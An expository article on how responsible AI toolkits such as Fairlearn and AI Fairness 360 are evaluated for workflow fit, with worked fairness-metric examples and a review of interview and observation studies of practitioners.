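# Evaluating responsible AI toolkits for fit with developers' workflows and deadlines

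## What the tools are and what fitting into a developer's work means

Responsible AI tools are software, templates, checklists and guides that help people address ethical problems while they build or deploy an AI system. Typical problems include a model that works worse for one group of people than for another, or a dataset with no record of where it came from. Several of the best-known tools date from 2018, when researchers at IBM, Microsoft, Google and various universities published them within a few months of each other. These tools were partly a response to measured failures. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, which made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 33% of darker-skinned women.

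Responsible AI toolkits are usually intended for working developers with deadlines. Evaluators have therefore mostly asked whether these developers can learn a tool quickly and use it within their team's existing software, steps and schedule. This is called workflow fit. How sensible that question is depends on what the tool requires of people, which varies a lot between tools.

### Kinds of tool and when a team uses them

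*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined 27 tools. Ten were software toolkits, six were documentation templates or similar records, and five were workshop guides or playbooks. The rest included third-party reviews and a license template. Nine of the 27 are for testing a model, four are for collecting and processing data, and only two are for deciding what problem to solve. The researchers picked the tools for variety, so these counts don't show how common each kind of tool is.

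A fairness toolkit is a software library that supplies fairness metrics, which measure the difference in treatment between groups, and mitigation methods, which are meant to reduce that measured difference. Developers mostly use these libraries at the testing stage because the metrics require a model's predictions. Some mitigation methods apply earlier, by altering the training data or changing how the model trains, while others adjust the outputs of a finished model.

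Documentation templates cover a longer stretch of the work. The datasheet that Gebru and colleagues proposed is a list of questions that follows a dataset's life: why someone made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is good for, and who distributes and maintains it. Gebru and colleagues want the dataset's creators to read every question before collecting any data, then answer each group of questions when they reach that stage. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) still treats the datasheet as the existing standard and adds security questions to it. The model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) describe in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, is a one- to two-page record that accompanies a model on release. It states the intended uses and the uses to avoid, and gives test results separately for each relevant group and for combinations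 of groups, such as older women.

Teams can use checklists and guides earlier than the other kinds of tool, while they are still discussing what to build. Checklists and guides need no code and often no data. They produce a conversation or a decision, which is hard to time and even harder to score. The kinds of tool overlap, although Gebru and colleagues insisted that a datasheet is not a checklist and worded its questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

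### Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360

Fairlearn is one of two fairness toolkits that recur throughout the research. It began at Microsoft in May 2018 and has had independent governance since 2021, according to its maintainers, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023), in *Fairlearn*. A developer installs it with `pip install fairlearn`, like any other Python package. Its central object, `MetricFrame`, takes one or more metrics, the true outcomes, the model's predictions, and a column that records each person's group. It returns a table with one row per group and has methods for finding the largest difference or smallest ratio between groups.

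Fairlearn's interface follows scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning. In scikit-learn, a developer calls `fit` to train a model and `predict` to get its predictions, and the functions that measure performance take true outcomes and predictions as inputs. `MetricFrame` accepts those functions unchanged. Fairlearn's mitigation methods also follow scikit-learn's pattern. For example, `ExponentiatedGradient` wraps an ordinary classifier and trains it under a fairness constraint, and the developer still calls `fit` and `predict`, with one extra argument for the group column. Fairlearn's *Get Started* demonstrates this method on census records of about 49,000 adults, using it to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. After mitigation, the model classifies 15.5% of women and 17.2% of men as high earners.

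IBM's AI Fairness 360 is broader. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) reported in *AI Fairness 360* that it had more than 71 metrics and nine mitigation algorithms at its release. Its original interface also borrows scikit-learn's method names, but the developer first has to convert the data into the toolkit's own dataset object. This means specifying which columns hold the features, the outcome and the protected attributes (such as race or sex), which group has historically had the advantage, and which outcome counts as favorable. Metrics take these objects and return numbers, while mitigation algorithms take one object and return a new one with a pointer to the previous version. A second interface, now the preferred one according to AI Fairness 360's *Getting Started*, works on ordinary tables from the pandas data library.

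### A worked example

Suppose a company uses a model to choose which job applicants to interview, and a developer wants to know whether the model treats two groups of applicants fairly. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Selected | 60 | 45 |
| Selected and qualified | 45 | 27 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 45% |
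| Share of qualified applicants selected | 90% | 90% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 30% | 25.7% |

Demographic parity, the simplest of the common metrics, requires equal selection rates across groups. If Ŷ = 1 means "selected", Y = 1 means "qualified" and A is the group, then P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) must be the same for every group a. In the example, the rates differ by 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15, and their ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, so demographic parity does not hold.

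Equal opportunity compares selection rates among qualified applicants only, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a). The rates are 45/50 in group A and 27/30 in group B, both 0.90, so the gap is zero. Equalized odds also requires equal selection rates among unqualified applicants, where the model selects 15 of 50 in group A and 18 of 70 in group B. Fairlearn's function for equalized odds returns the larger of the two gaps, here about 0.043.

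So the same model has a gap of 15 points, 0 points or 4 points, depending on the measure. All three figures are correct, and a developer who has the predictions loaded can compute them in minutes. Deciding which one matters takes longer, because that requires knowing what "qualified" means in the data.

If "qualified" records the result of a fair skills test, the zero gap is reassuring. Equalizing the selection rates would mean selecting 15 more people from group B, for a total of 60, but only three qualified members of the group are still unselected, so at least 12 of the 15 would have failed the test. If "qualified" instead records the opinions of past managers who marked group B down, the count of 30 qualified members is too low. The 90% then shows only that the model agrees with the managers, and the 15-point gap in selection rates is the better warning.

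Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* gives similar guidance. Demographic parity may suit data with known biases. Equal opportunity may suit trustworthy historical data when missing a qualified person does much more harm than selecting an unqualified one, and equalized odds may suit cases where the two errors are about equally harmful. No library can check which of these descriptions fits a particular company.

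Developers often treat a selection-rate ratio of 0.8 as a pass mark, which the example, at 0.75, would fail. The threshold comes from US federal employment law, where it helps to establish an initial case of discrimination but does not settle one. Fairlearn's maintainers consider its use as a general test of fairness wrong in many scenarios. Even in hiring, where the rule applies, a ratio of 0.81 would not show that the model was fair.

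The 90% for group B is based on 30 people, so its standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 97%. The perfect equality in the table could easily be luck. For this reason, Fairlearn's maintainers advise printing the number of people in each group next to the metrics.

Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* divides the work into four steps: identify the types of harm, identify the groups that might be harmed, quantify the harm, and compare it across groups. The library's code handles the last two steps, but people have to identify the harms and groups and choose what to quantify.

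### The parts of workflow fit

"Fits the workflow" covers at least five things that an evaluator can measure separately. A tool can do well on some and badly on others, so the phrase is too loose to test as it stands.

Compatibility with existing code is the most technical of them. An evaluator can count the lines a developer has to change, the data conversions, and the errors that appear when the tool joins a working pipeline. *The AI Fairness 360 toolkit is becoming even more accessible*, an article on the trade site DevOps.com, acknowledged that moving between AI Fairness 360's algorithms and scikit-learn's broke the workflow and forced developers to convert data back and forth. The IBM team responded with the scikit-learn-compatible interface, but the toolkit's *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference* still warns that the interface lacks some of the toolkit's functions, and a few of the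 methods that alter training data cannot follow scikit-learn's conventions at all. Compatibility also has to be maintained as other libraries change. Much of the work in Fairlearn's *v0.12.0* release went into keeping up with a new version of scikit-learn.

Time to a first result runs from the start of installation to the first output on the developer's own data. Fairlearn's introductory tutorial is titled "Fairlearn in 10 minutes", and ten minutes seems plausible for a developer like the one above if printing 0.15 counts as a result. Working out whether 0.15 is the number to worry about will probably take longer.

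That difference affects how much developers have to read. Fairlearn's maintainers state that the ten-minute tutorial is for people "already intimately familiar with fairness in ML" and send everyone else to the much longer user guide. Bellamy and colleagues built many metrics into AI Fairness 360 because they thought no single one was best in all contexts, and they left users to choose based on their knowledge of the subject and their "worldview". An evaluator could count the pages a developer reads before using a tool correctly. Counting only those needed to get the tool running would give a much smaller, misleading figure.

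Documentation tends to need more people than computing a metric, which one developer can do alone. Mitchell and colleagues write that a team has to work with policy, privacy and legal experts to decide which groups it may responsibly infer from images of people. A datasheet includes questions about who funded the dataset, what the workers who collected it earned, and whether the people in it consented. A developer who received the file from another department may know none of this, and would then need time to find the colleague who does.

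Some work recurs with every release. A script can run a metric call on each new version of the model with almost no extra labor. Gebru and colleagues ask for an updated datasheet with each updated version of the dataset, and they do not intend anyone to automate the writing, because the effort is meant to make the dataset's creators reflect and perhaps change course. A team that generated its datasheets automatically would fit them more easily into its workflow but lose most of the reflection that the template was designed to prompt.

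Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a developer, are further reducing the mechanical work. Tessl's *fairlearn fairness* is a ready-made set of agent instructions for installing Fairlearn and computing accuracy and selection rates by group. Using it can save the developer from having to learn the interface, but the developer still has to judge whether the managers' ratings are trustworthy.

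### Usability, efficacy, effectiveness and adoption

Workflow fit describes how a tool fits into a developer's job. Four other terms describe how well the tool performs, and people discussing these tools often use the terms interchangeably.

Usability is how easily the intended users can operate a tool as its designers meant. Efficacy is how far the tool produces the intended result under ideal test conditions. Effectiveness is how far using it in a real setting causes the intended change in development practice or in the finished system. Berman and colleagues describe efficacy as whether the tool can work, and effectiveness as whether it makes a difference when people use it. Adoption is how many people or teams use the tool. Outsiders can rarely count users directly, so Berman and colleagues used indirect signs such as academic citations, copies of the code on GitHub, and inclusion in commercial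 platforms. They found no evidence of use for seven of the 27 tools they studied.

The hiring company example shows how much these can differ. Say the developer installs Fairlearn quickly, understands the documentation easily and reports the 15-point gap accurately. Usability is excellent. In a laboratory test, a mitigation method nearly equalizes the two selection rates on the same data, so efficacy is also good by the standard of demographic parity. The developer's manager then looks at the results, prefers the metric on which the gap is zero, and releases the model unchanged without asking where the "qualified" labels came from. The toolkit has had no effect on the system. If the company now runs the metric on every release but nobody reads the output, adoption will look strong for years even though effectiveness remains zero.

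A tool that is used only once, and with difficulty, can still change what a company builds. The team might instead fill in a datasheet for its applicant data, complain about it for two weeks, and need help from the personnel department to finish. The datasheet would score badly in a usability study. But in answering a question about how the data was labeled, the team could discover that "qualified" means "a past manager liked this person", and replace the labels before training another model.

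## Interviews and reviews: where the design requirements come from

The idea that a responsible AI tool should be quick to learn and easy to add to existing work comes largely from researchers' interviews with practitioners about their needs and the obstacles they faced. Toolmakers turned the answers into design requirements, which evaluators then used to judge tools.

### From stated needs to a standard

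Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) made an early case for this approach in *Improving fairness in machine learning systems*. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 large companies and surveyed 267 practitioners. Researchers had already produced many algorithms for measuring and reducing unfairness, but Holstein and colleagues argued that such tools would help industry only if their designers understood real-world needs.

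Some of those needs are hard for outsiders to guess. In *A Framework for Fairness*, a review of research on fairness tools, Richardson and Gilbert (2021) point out that many fairness metrics require a record of each person's group, which many practitioners cannot access. They also cite interviews in which practitioners said that academic methods did not fit smoothly into industry pipelines and took a lot of energy to implement. The practitioners wanted guidance for their own field, analyses that would run on large datasets, and help with explaining results to managers and other non-specialists.

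Only some of these requests are about convenience. Help with explaining a result to a manager could easily give a developer more work, since it adds a report and a meeting.

Companies that sell software hear about users' wishes more directly. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an article about the company's open-source tools, says customers of its model-building platform asked for ways to explain models, validate them and assess their fairness. Customers later asked to use these tools together in one interface. Staff met weekly for two to three months to design it, and it became the Responsible AI dashboard. Besmira Nushi, a researcher on the project, says that turning research code into a usable tool means understanding what would make data scientists "more productive". These requests are good evidence of what customers will use, but they come from people who already want to do this work, and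 few customers are likely to ask for a tool that interrupts them more.

A need can also change meaning when it becomes a requirement. Suppose a developer tells an interviewer that there is never time for fairness work. A toolmaker concludes that the tool must be quick to learn, and an evaluator then times new users. Each step is reasonable, but the developer may have meant that no manager ever schedules the work, in which case cutting the learning time from two hours to ten minutes won't help much.

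Academic publishing gives researchers another reason to focus on ease of use. Berman and colleagues cite Dan Olsen, a user interface researcher, who described a "usability trap" in which researchers see a usability experiment, however flawed, as a condition of getting published. A small team can also run such an experiment in a few weeks, whereas a change in how a company builds its models could take a year to show up.

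### Lee and Singh's comparison of six toolkits

Lee and Singh (2021), in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, compared the strengths and weaknesses of six toolkits, including AI Fairness 360 and Google's What-If Tool, a visual interface for probing a model. They then used a focus group, interviews and an anonymous survey to find out what practitioners needed. They found several gaps between the toolkits and these needs, including compatibility problems, poor integration with other tools, and inadequate documentation and support.

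Toolmakers can fix compatibility and integration without changing what a developer has to know. IBM did some of this with AI Fairness 360's second interface. Documentation is harder to fix because it has to make up for missing knowledge. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) lists Lee and Singh's interviews among several studies in which practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits often did not understand how the metrics differed. One example is the difference between equal opportunity and disparate impact (the ratio of selection rates). In the earlier hiring example, a developer who treated the two as interchangeable could report the model as either failing or perfect.

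This confusion could reflect a defect in the tool or a lack of training, but evaluators have mostly treated it as a defect. Berman and colleagues found that when participants misused a tool, evaluators tended to blame its design rather than the evaluators' own onboarding or support. This is one way a gap in people's knowledge becomes a requirement for simpler software.

### A simulated decision, a rubric and a set of guidelines

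In *Towards Fairness in Practice*, Richardson, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2021) had 20 practitioners use fairness toolkits to help make critical decisions in a simulated scenario, then collected their feedback through a survey and interviews. This is probably the study Berman and colleagues describe, in which each participant played the decision-maker for a team and reviewed a notebook of analysis, supposedly by a teammate. If so, the setup left out the debate a real team would have about the result.

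The toolkits strongly influenced participants' decisions, although the design and presentation of the fairness results left "much to be desired". This is worrying because a chart that sways people who only half understand it could do more harm if it became easier to produce. Some practitioners seem aware of the risk. Richardson and Gilbert mention interviewees who suspected they would rely on fairness tools too much or too little.

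Richardson and colleagues used the feedback to write a rubric for identifying the critical components of a fairness toolkit. The review by Richardson and Gilbert, from later the same year, lists features that practitioners requested after trying fairness tools. It is a summary of requests and not the rubric itself, but an evaluator can score a toolkit against it in much the same way. According to the list, a toolkit should:

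- work with many kinds of prediction task, model and data
- detect bias and also mitigate it
- intervene at different stages of development
- allow any choice of fairness and performance criteria
- offer several types of explanation
- recommend next steps
- come with demos and tutorials

To score a toolkit, an evaluator would read the documentation or run the code and record whether the toolkit has each feature fully, partly or not at all. AI Fairness 360 would do well on tutorials, and on mitigation and stages because it has methods that apply before, during and after training. As Richardson and Gilbert describe it, the toolkit has no charts of its own but comes with guidance on using it alongside LIME, a separate tool for explaining predictions, so it might get partial credit for explanations. Aequitas, an auditing toolkit from the University of Chicago, would lose marks because it only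 handles classification models and does not mitigate the unfairness it measures.

The total depends on how the evaluator weights the features. Equal weights would favor AI Fairness 360, but a company that only wants to audit its hiring model doesn't need mitigation algorithms and might be better off with Aequitas. A toolkit with all seven features could still leave that company trusting its managers' biased ratings, because the list covers only what a toolkit contains, not whether people reach sound conclusions with it.

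The list does not include speed. The demos and tutorials that practitioners wanted would, if anything, give them more to read, and the recommended next steps would help them after the result appears.

Later research applied similar methods to written guidance. In 2024, Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues compiled 22 responsible AI guidelines, built them into an interactive tool, and tested them with 14 researchers, engineers, designers and managers at one large technology company. They concluded from interviews that people in all these roles could use the guidelines, and that the guidelines encouraged reflection on ethics early in development. Including several roles is better than testing developers alone, because a developer often cannot act on a problem without a manager's agreement. But the evidence comes from interviews with 14 people at one company who had just tried the tool, so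 it cannot show whether any of them later built anything differently.

### What tool papers require and how researchers test it

Berman and colleagues examined how common this style of evaluation was. They searched for responsible AI tools in late 2022 and found 243. They excluded 98, mostly because they were single algorithms, broad ethical principles, or not really tools. From the remaining 145 they chose the 27 described earlier, 15 of which came from industry. They also selected 37 publications that discuss these tools. They used only public documents because prospective users and regulators can't consult anything else. Their study therefore leaves out companies' internal evaluations, which might be quite different.

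The publications contain a recognizable set of requirements:

- The tool should fit into the existing workflow, with little or no new code.
- Users should be able to try its features without reading documentation.
- Onboarding should be rapid, because people at work are short of time.
- The tool should suit busy practitioners, which some publications express as being "approachable" or "easily adopted".
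- Users should be able to test hypotheses quickly.

Most of these requirements have less evidence behind them than one might expect. According to Berman and colleagues' tables, the requirements for little code, no reading, easy adoption, approachability and quick testing come from four publications. Three demonstrated their tool with an illustrative case study, and the fourth used a worked example. Neither method involves asking a sample of developers what they want. The onboarding requirement comes from a different publication that used a survey. The four may have relied on earlier interviews, but the requirement that nobody should have to read the documentation looks more like a toolmaker's assumption than a finding. It is also hard to reconcile with the practitioners' request for tutorials.

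A requirement like this then becomes the benchmark for a usability evaluation. Its value as a benchmark is disputed for tools meant to change how people work, and Berman and colleagues have doubts about it. More basically, they find that few researchers have tested anything else. Only four of the 37 publications discuss effectiveness directly. One reports a classroom trial of a workshop guide, and another reports a series of pilot workshops; both describe what they studied as "initial effectiveness". A third attributes the "societal impact" of a workshop guide to its effectiveness in helping people explore ethical considerations. The fourth only warns that user-focused metrics capture just part of what makes a project succeed. So at most two of the 37 set out to gather evidence of effectiveness, and neither followed a product team through a release.

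Many of the evaluations are described as "realistic" or "real world", which usually means that the participants or the task resemble those the toolkit is meant for in some respect. The tasks often use the same few public datasets, such as 1994 US census records or COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records for predicting reoffending. Sharing datasets makes studies easier to compare, but it also spares participants much of the work that takes time in a company, such as finding out who labeled the data and getting permission to use it.

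### Two bodies of research

The review by Deng and colleagues, published in August 2026, covers 161 peer-reviewed studies that appeared between 2019 and August 2025, a larger and more recent set than Berman's team collected. While Berman's team reviewed publications about particular tools to see how they had been evaluated, Deng's team reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry to learn what they do and what obstacles they face, whether or not a tool was involved.

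A trial with students or a worked example with no human participants therefore counts only in the first collection. An interview study of how product teams handle user complaints would count only in the second. Some studies probably belong to both, so adding the two columns below together would count them twice. A single study can also use several methods.

| Method | Tool evaluations (37 publications) | Industry practice (161 studies) |
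|---|---|---|
| Interviews | at least 7 | 106 |
| Surveys | 3 standalone, 7 as a follow-up | 28 |
| Workshops | 9 | 26 |
| Think-aloud studies | 3 | no count given |
| Focus groups | 2 | no count given |
| Contextual inquiry | 2 | 3 |
| Controlled experiments | no count given | 2 |
| Worked examples | 7 | outside the scope |
| Illustrative case studies | 4 | outside the scope |
| Toolmakers' own experience | 3 | outside the scope |

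About two-thirds of the 161 studies of industry practice used interviews, so what Deng and colleagues report about deadlines and management support comes mostly from employees' own accounts. At most five of the studies used either contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks about it as they go, or a controlled experiment, in which a researcher assigns some people to use a tool and compares them with others assigned to work without it or with an alternative. These two methods come closest to showing what people do and what a tool changes.

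The interview studies had 27 participants on average and the workshops had 12. Surveys averaged 201, but a few with up to about 1,000 participants raised that average. The number of studies grew from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024, and interviews remain a standard choice. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Burke and Fiesler (2025) interviewed 21 fairness experts from universities and industry about the business constraints on fairness evaluation. *Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025) reports interviews with 11 practitioners at large technology companies who work on recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show a user.

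### What interviews can and cannot show

Interviews are the most direct way to learn people's reasons. The 11 practitioners in *Fairness Practices in Industry* relied on metrics they found intuitive rather than academic ones. A researcher might have learned from a log of their code that they never computed equalized odds, but not why. The developer in the hiring example might have avoided equalized odds because the function was hard to find, because a lawyer objected, or because nobody on the team could explain the result to a manager. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and only the first needs a better interface.

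Even small interview studies are also good at finding obstacles. If one developer in ten faces an obstacle, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). A sample of 20 is much less useful for estimating how common an obstacle is. If ten of the 20 mention it, the standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all developers who face it is about 28% to 72%. Interviewers seldom choose people at random, so the true uncertainty is larger. This is why Holstein and colleagues added a survey to their interviews, as did Lee and Singh.

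The other problem is that interviews record what people say about their work rather than what they do, and a bigger sample would not solve this. Interviews usually take place when nobody is waiting for a release. A developer may sincerely say that she would run a fairness check if it took ten minutes, then skip it on the afternoon the model is due. People also forget how long tasks took, and they may not want to tell a researcher who studies fairness that they never think about it.

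People interviewed about a toolkit can also be wrong about how well they understand it. Richardson and Gilbert describe a study in which users had to pick a toolkit's functions from a list. Most greatly overestimated what it could do, and many trusted results they did not completely understand. If those users had told an interviewer that the tool was clear and helpful, they would have conveyed their confidence accurately but given a misleading picture of how well they understood the tool.

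Putting practitioners in a scenario, as Richardson and colleagues did, partly addresses this because participants react to real output from a toolkit. But the scenario still leaves out the deadline and the rest of the job. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) criticizes both 2021 studies because neither had practitioners use a toolkit within a real machine learning task, and then observes people doing such a task.

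Interview evidence is stronger when many studies agree. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that practitioners lacked expertise or training, even when responsible AI was part of their job. Interviewees' bad memory or politeness is unlikely to explain a result that so many research teams obtained with different people over six years. But this result raises a problem for the usual design requirements. If practitioners most often lack knowledge, a tool they can use without reading anything is unlikely to provide it.

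### Who gets interviewed

Researchers find it hard to get access to companies, so they often start with people they know. In at least eight of the publications that Berman and colleagues studied, researchers recruited participants through direct contacts, online forums for practitioners, or referrals from other participants. In four, they recruited only inside the large technology company where they worked, and four focused on computer science students. Only one publication reported its participants' demographic backgrounds.

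Recruiting this way can change the results considerably. Suppose one developer in ten has tried a fairness toolkit, and those who have are five times as likely to be interviewed, because they know the researchers or care about the subject. They would then make up about 36% of interviewees (0.5 / 1.4). These figures are invented, but real samples seem likely to be skewed in the same direction. Only people who have tried a toolkit can complain about its installation and charts, so interviewing too few developers who never had a reason to open one would make the interface look like a bigger part of the problem than it is.

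The skew is partial. Deng and colleagues report that participants in many of the earlier studies, including Lee and Singh's, had often never used such a toolkit or even heard of one. But such participants still agreed to spend an hour discussing fairness, so they are probably more interested in it than most of their colleagues.

Participants' employers and countries also matter. Richardson's CV mentions a user study of fairness tools in the workplace during a 2020 internship at Spotify, mentored by two co-authors of the rubric paper. This study probably produced the rubric. A company that hires an intern to study fairness tools is unusually supportive of them, and smaller companies may have nobody who works on responsible AI. Only nine of the 161 studies in the 2026 review included participants from Asia. The US was the most common source of participants by either of the review's conflicting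 figures, which are 130 of the 161 studies in one place and about 38% in another.

The researchers are a fairly small group. Three of the five people who wrote the 2019 interview study, Kenneth Holstein, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, also co-wrote the 2026 review, and a fourth, Miro Dudík, helps to maintain Fairlearn. The reviewers began their search with 45 papers they already knew, but then searched several databases and followed citations until they found no new papers. Such close contact helps toolmakers learn what users want, but it also makes agreement between an interview study, a toolkit's design and a later review weaker confirmation than if they came from three unconnected groups.

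Researchers could make the skew easier to judge by reporting how many people they invited, how many refused, and how many participants had used a responsible AI tool before. A short questionnaire for those who refuse would also help, because developers too busy for an interview are the kind of users toolmakers say they design for.

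## Observation of first use: what developers do in a one-hour session

Interviews miss some mistakes because the people making them don't know they are mistakes, so researchers have to watch people work to find them. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), did this with 11 practitioners who had never used a fairness toolkit. They heard strong support for toolkits that fit practitioners' workflows and saw a good deal of careless use, often by the same people.

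### Eleven practitioners and two unfamiliar toolkits

The researchers recruited through personal contacts, who passed the invitation on to others. They wanted people who had encountered a fairness problem at work but had never tried a toolkit. Forty-one practitioners responded, 23 answered the follow-up email, 14 booked a session, 12 turned up and 11 finished. Participants had three years of machine learning experience on average, and at least eight of the 11 worked for organizations with 5,000 or more employees. Because so many people dropped out, the 11 were probably keener than most.

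Before the session, each participant did a modeling task in an online notebook, which they said took 30 to 60 minutes. The data included the grades, sex, home address and parents' education of about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools. Participants had to predict students' future performance so that teachers could decide who should get extra tutoring. They explored the data, decided exactly what to predict, trained a model and answered questions about their choices. The researchers avoided better-known datasets such as COMPAS because they wanted to see people think through an unfamiliar problem.

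The live session lasted 60 minutes. Participants spent five to ten minutes explaining their answers, then had 30 minutes to explore Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, splitting the time roughly equally. As this was a think-aloud study, they said what they were thinking as they went. They had at most 25 minutes left to choose one toolkit, write code to measure and reduce unfairness in their own model, and discuss whether they would use the toolkit at work.

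Seventy-one people started the anonymous online survey that followed. Of these, 56 completed at least one section and 21 completed all of it, so between 21 and 56 people answered each question.

### What participants wanted from a toolkit

Ten of the 11 participants said a toolkit must integrate easily with their existing workflow before their workplace could adopt it. Eight said Fairlearn closely resembles scikit-learn, their usual library, and believed this would help them add it to their existing code. An engineer at a small legal technology firm said the first thing to consider was how easily they could add the toolkit to a current project.

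These comments came from an observed session but are closer to interview evidence, because nobody connected a toolkit to their company's own code. Everyone worked in a notebook the researchers supplied, so the ten were stating a condition and the eight were predicting that familiar syntax would save them trouble. The prediction is plausible, but AI Fairness 360's original interface also used scikit-learn's method names and still required developers to convert their data. The researchers note that the result agrees with Lee and Singh's earlier work on integration, but Lee and Singh are co-authors of the 2022 study, so this isn't independent confirmation.

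Some participants were also more interested in learning about fairness, which takes time, than in fixing a current project. One business analyst said their company had few resources for learning about it. In the survey, 32 of 39 respondents (82%) said they would likely explore a toolkit to learn fairness concepts and terms, and 27 (69%) wanted to learn how people usually deal with fairness problems. Two participants went straight to the toolkits' source code to see whether they could use it to build their own tools, and they cared more about a clear, well-organized codebase than a quick tutorial.

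### What they did with the toolkits

Seven participants first treated the student task as regression, predicting a number such as a final grade. Both toolkits offered better support for classification, in which a model sorts people into categories, and five of the seven switched to it. A data scientist in financial services replaced a linear regression with the type of classifier in Fairlearn's example notebook to make the example easier to follow.

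Switching to a yes-or-no prediction may suit the decision, since a school either offers a student tutoring or doesn't, but it discards information. If the cutoff is a grade of 10 out of 20, a student heading for 9 and a student heading for 3 end up in the same category, and a school with one place left has no basis for choosing between them. Two participants objected to letting the toolkit determine the type of problem. The five who switched changed their work to suit the toolkit, so it did not fit their workflow.

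Most participants copied code directly from tutorials or documentation. Developers often do this with new libraries, and it usually does little harm, but it is riskier with a fairness toolkit because the example contains someone else's judgment about what is fair. Fairlearn's introductory example aims for demographic parity. A developer who copied it and changed only the column names would be trying to give boys and girls tutoring at the same rate, even if one group needed it much more.

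Only one participant, a retail data scientist with an academic background in sociology, tried to reason through what a particular choice of metric or sensitive feature might imply. One person is too few to show that the sociology background was the reason, but using fairness metrics requires a kind of judgment that programming courses rarely teach.

The most common mistake was trying to make the model fair by simply removing or ignoring sensitive features. Nine participants assumed that sex was such a feature, and seven of them made this mistake, including the data scientist with the sociology background. The participant numbers printed beside the two counts don't fully match, so "seven of nine" may be off by one, but all seven were among the 11 who finished. Going by the same numbers, five of the eight people who noticed Fairlearn's similarity to scikit-learn also made this mistake. The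 familiar syntax may well have made the toolkit easier for them to use, but it could not help them decide how to handle sex as a feature.

### Why removing a sensitive feature can leave unfairness in place

Computer scientists call this approach "fairness through unawareness". The idea is that a model cannot discriminate by sex if it doesn't know anyone's sex. An invented example shows how it fails.

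Suppose a school trains a model to decide who gets tutoring, and its only record of past need is whether a teacher flagged the student. Among 100 boys and 100 girls who were struggling equally, teachers flagged fewer of the girls.

| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling students | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by a teacher | 60 | 30 |
| In the sports club | 80 | 20 |

Within each sex, teachers flagged club members and other students at the same rate, so club membership has no connection with need.

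1. The developer deletes the sex column. The teachers' flags, which the model learns from, stay as they were.
2. During training, the model picks up differences between students in the remaining columns. Teachers flagged 48 boys and 6 girls among the 100 club members, or 54%. They flagged 12 boys and 24 girls among the 100 other students, or 36%.
3. The model therefore treats club membership as a sign of needing help, when it is really a sign of being a boy.
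4. The school offers tutoring to every student whose predicted chance of a flag is above 50%. This means all the club members, who are 80 boys and 20 girls.

The gap between boys and girls is now 60 percentage points, twice the gap in the teachers' flags. Deleting the column helped, because a model given each student's sex would have predicted 60% for every boy and 30% for every girl, and the school would have tutored all of the boys and none of the girls. But tutoring 80% of the boys and 20% of the girls is still far from fair when the two groups have equal needs.

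A proxy is a column, such as club membership, that carries information about a sensitive feature. None of the seven participants considered whether a neutral-looking column might be a proxy. Real data can contain many weak proxies, and a model can combine them to recover much of the information the developer removed.

Removing a column such as sex can also cause errors when the same fact means different things in different groups. Frequent absence might be a sign of trouble at school for most boys, while girls in the same town more often stay home to look after younger siblings. Without the sex column, a model has to apply one rule to everybody and will probably misjudge at least one group.

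Developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping the column for testing the model with `MetricFrame`, even if the model must not use it as an input. If they delete the column, nobody can calculate the 60-point gap.

### Was the session itself the reason for the hurry?

Some participants looked for the quickest way to get started. The legal technology engineer wanted a short tutorial before opening either toolkit's website, and two others searched for an example notebook they could follow. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues concluded that rapid onboarding was one of four design requirements, along with support for learning, easy integration and reusable code. The onboarding requirement in Berman and colleagues' review is worded very similarly, so it may well have come from this small study.

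The researchers acknowledged that participants might have hurried to finish the session on time. When they raised this, participants said they would do the same at work. A manager at a consulting firm said "there is always a time constraint in the real work". In the survey, 14 of 24 respondents (58%) agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness issue. With so few answers, the standard 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 78%. Eleven respondents said their organization would give them enough time and resources to address a fairness concern, and ten said it would not.

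Some evidence suggests that developers are short of time, but outside the session it all comes from what people said about themselves. Inside the session, everyone had the same time limit, so we can't tell whether they hurried because of the limit or out of habit. The researchers could have given a randomly chosen half of the participants a whole afternoon. If those participants had copied the same examples, lack of time would have been a poor explanation for the copying, and a quicker toolkit would have been unlikely to help.

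Lack of time probably doesn't explain the deleted columns, because participants seem to have made that choice largely while preparing their models, before the live session and its 30-minute limit. For the same reason, the toolkits can't have caused the mistake. The simplest explanation is that most participants didn't know about proxies and would have had to read something to learn about them.

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues recognized that practitioners under pressure won't use a toolkit that takes too long to learn, but that making it too quick to learn may encourage irresponsible use. The researchers suggest that toolmakers add warnings about common mistakes, built-in checklists and worked examples with enough context to show when a method applies.

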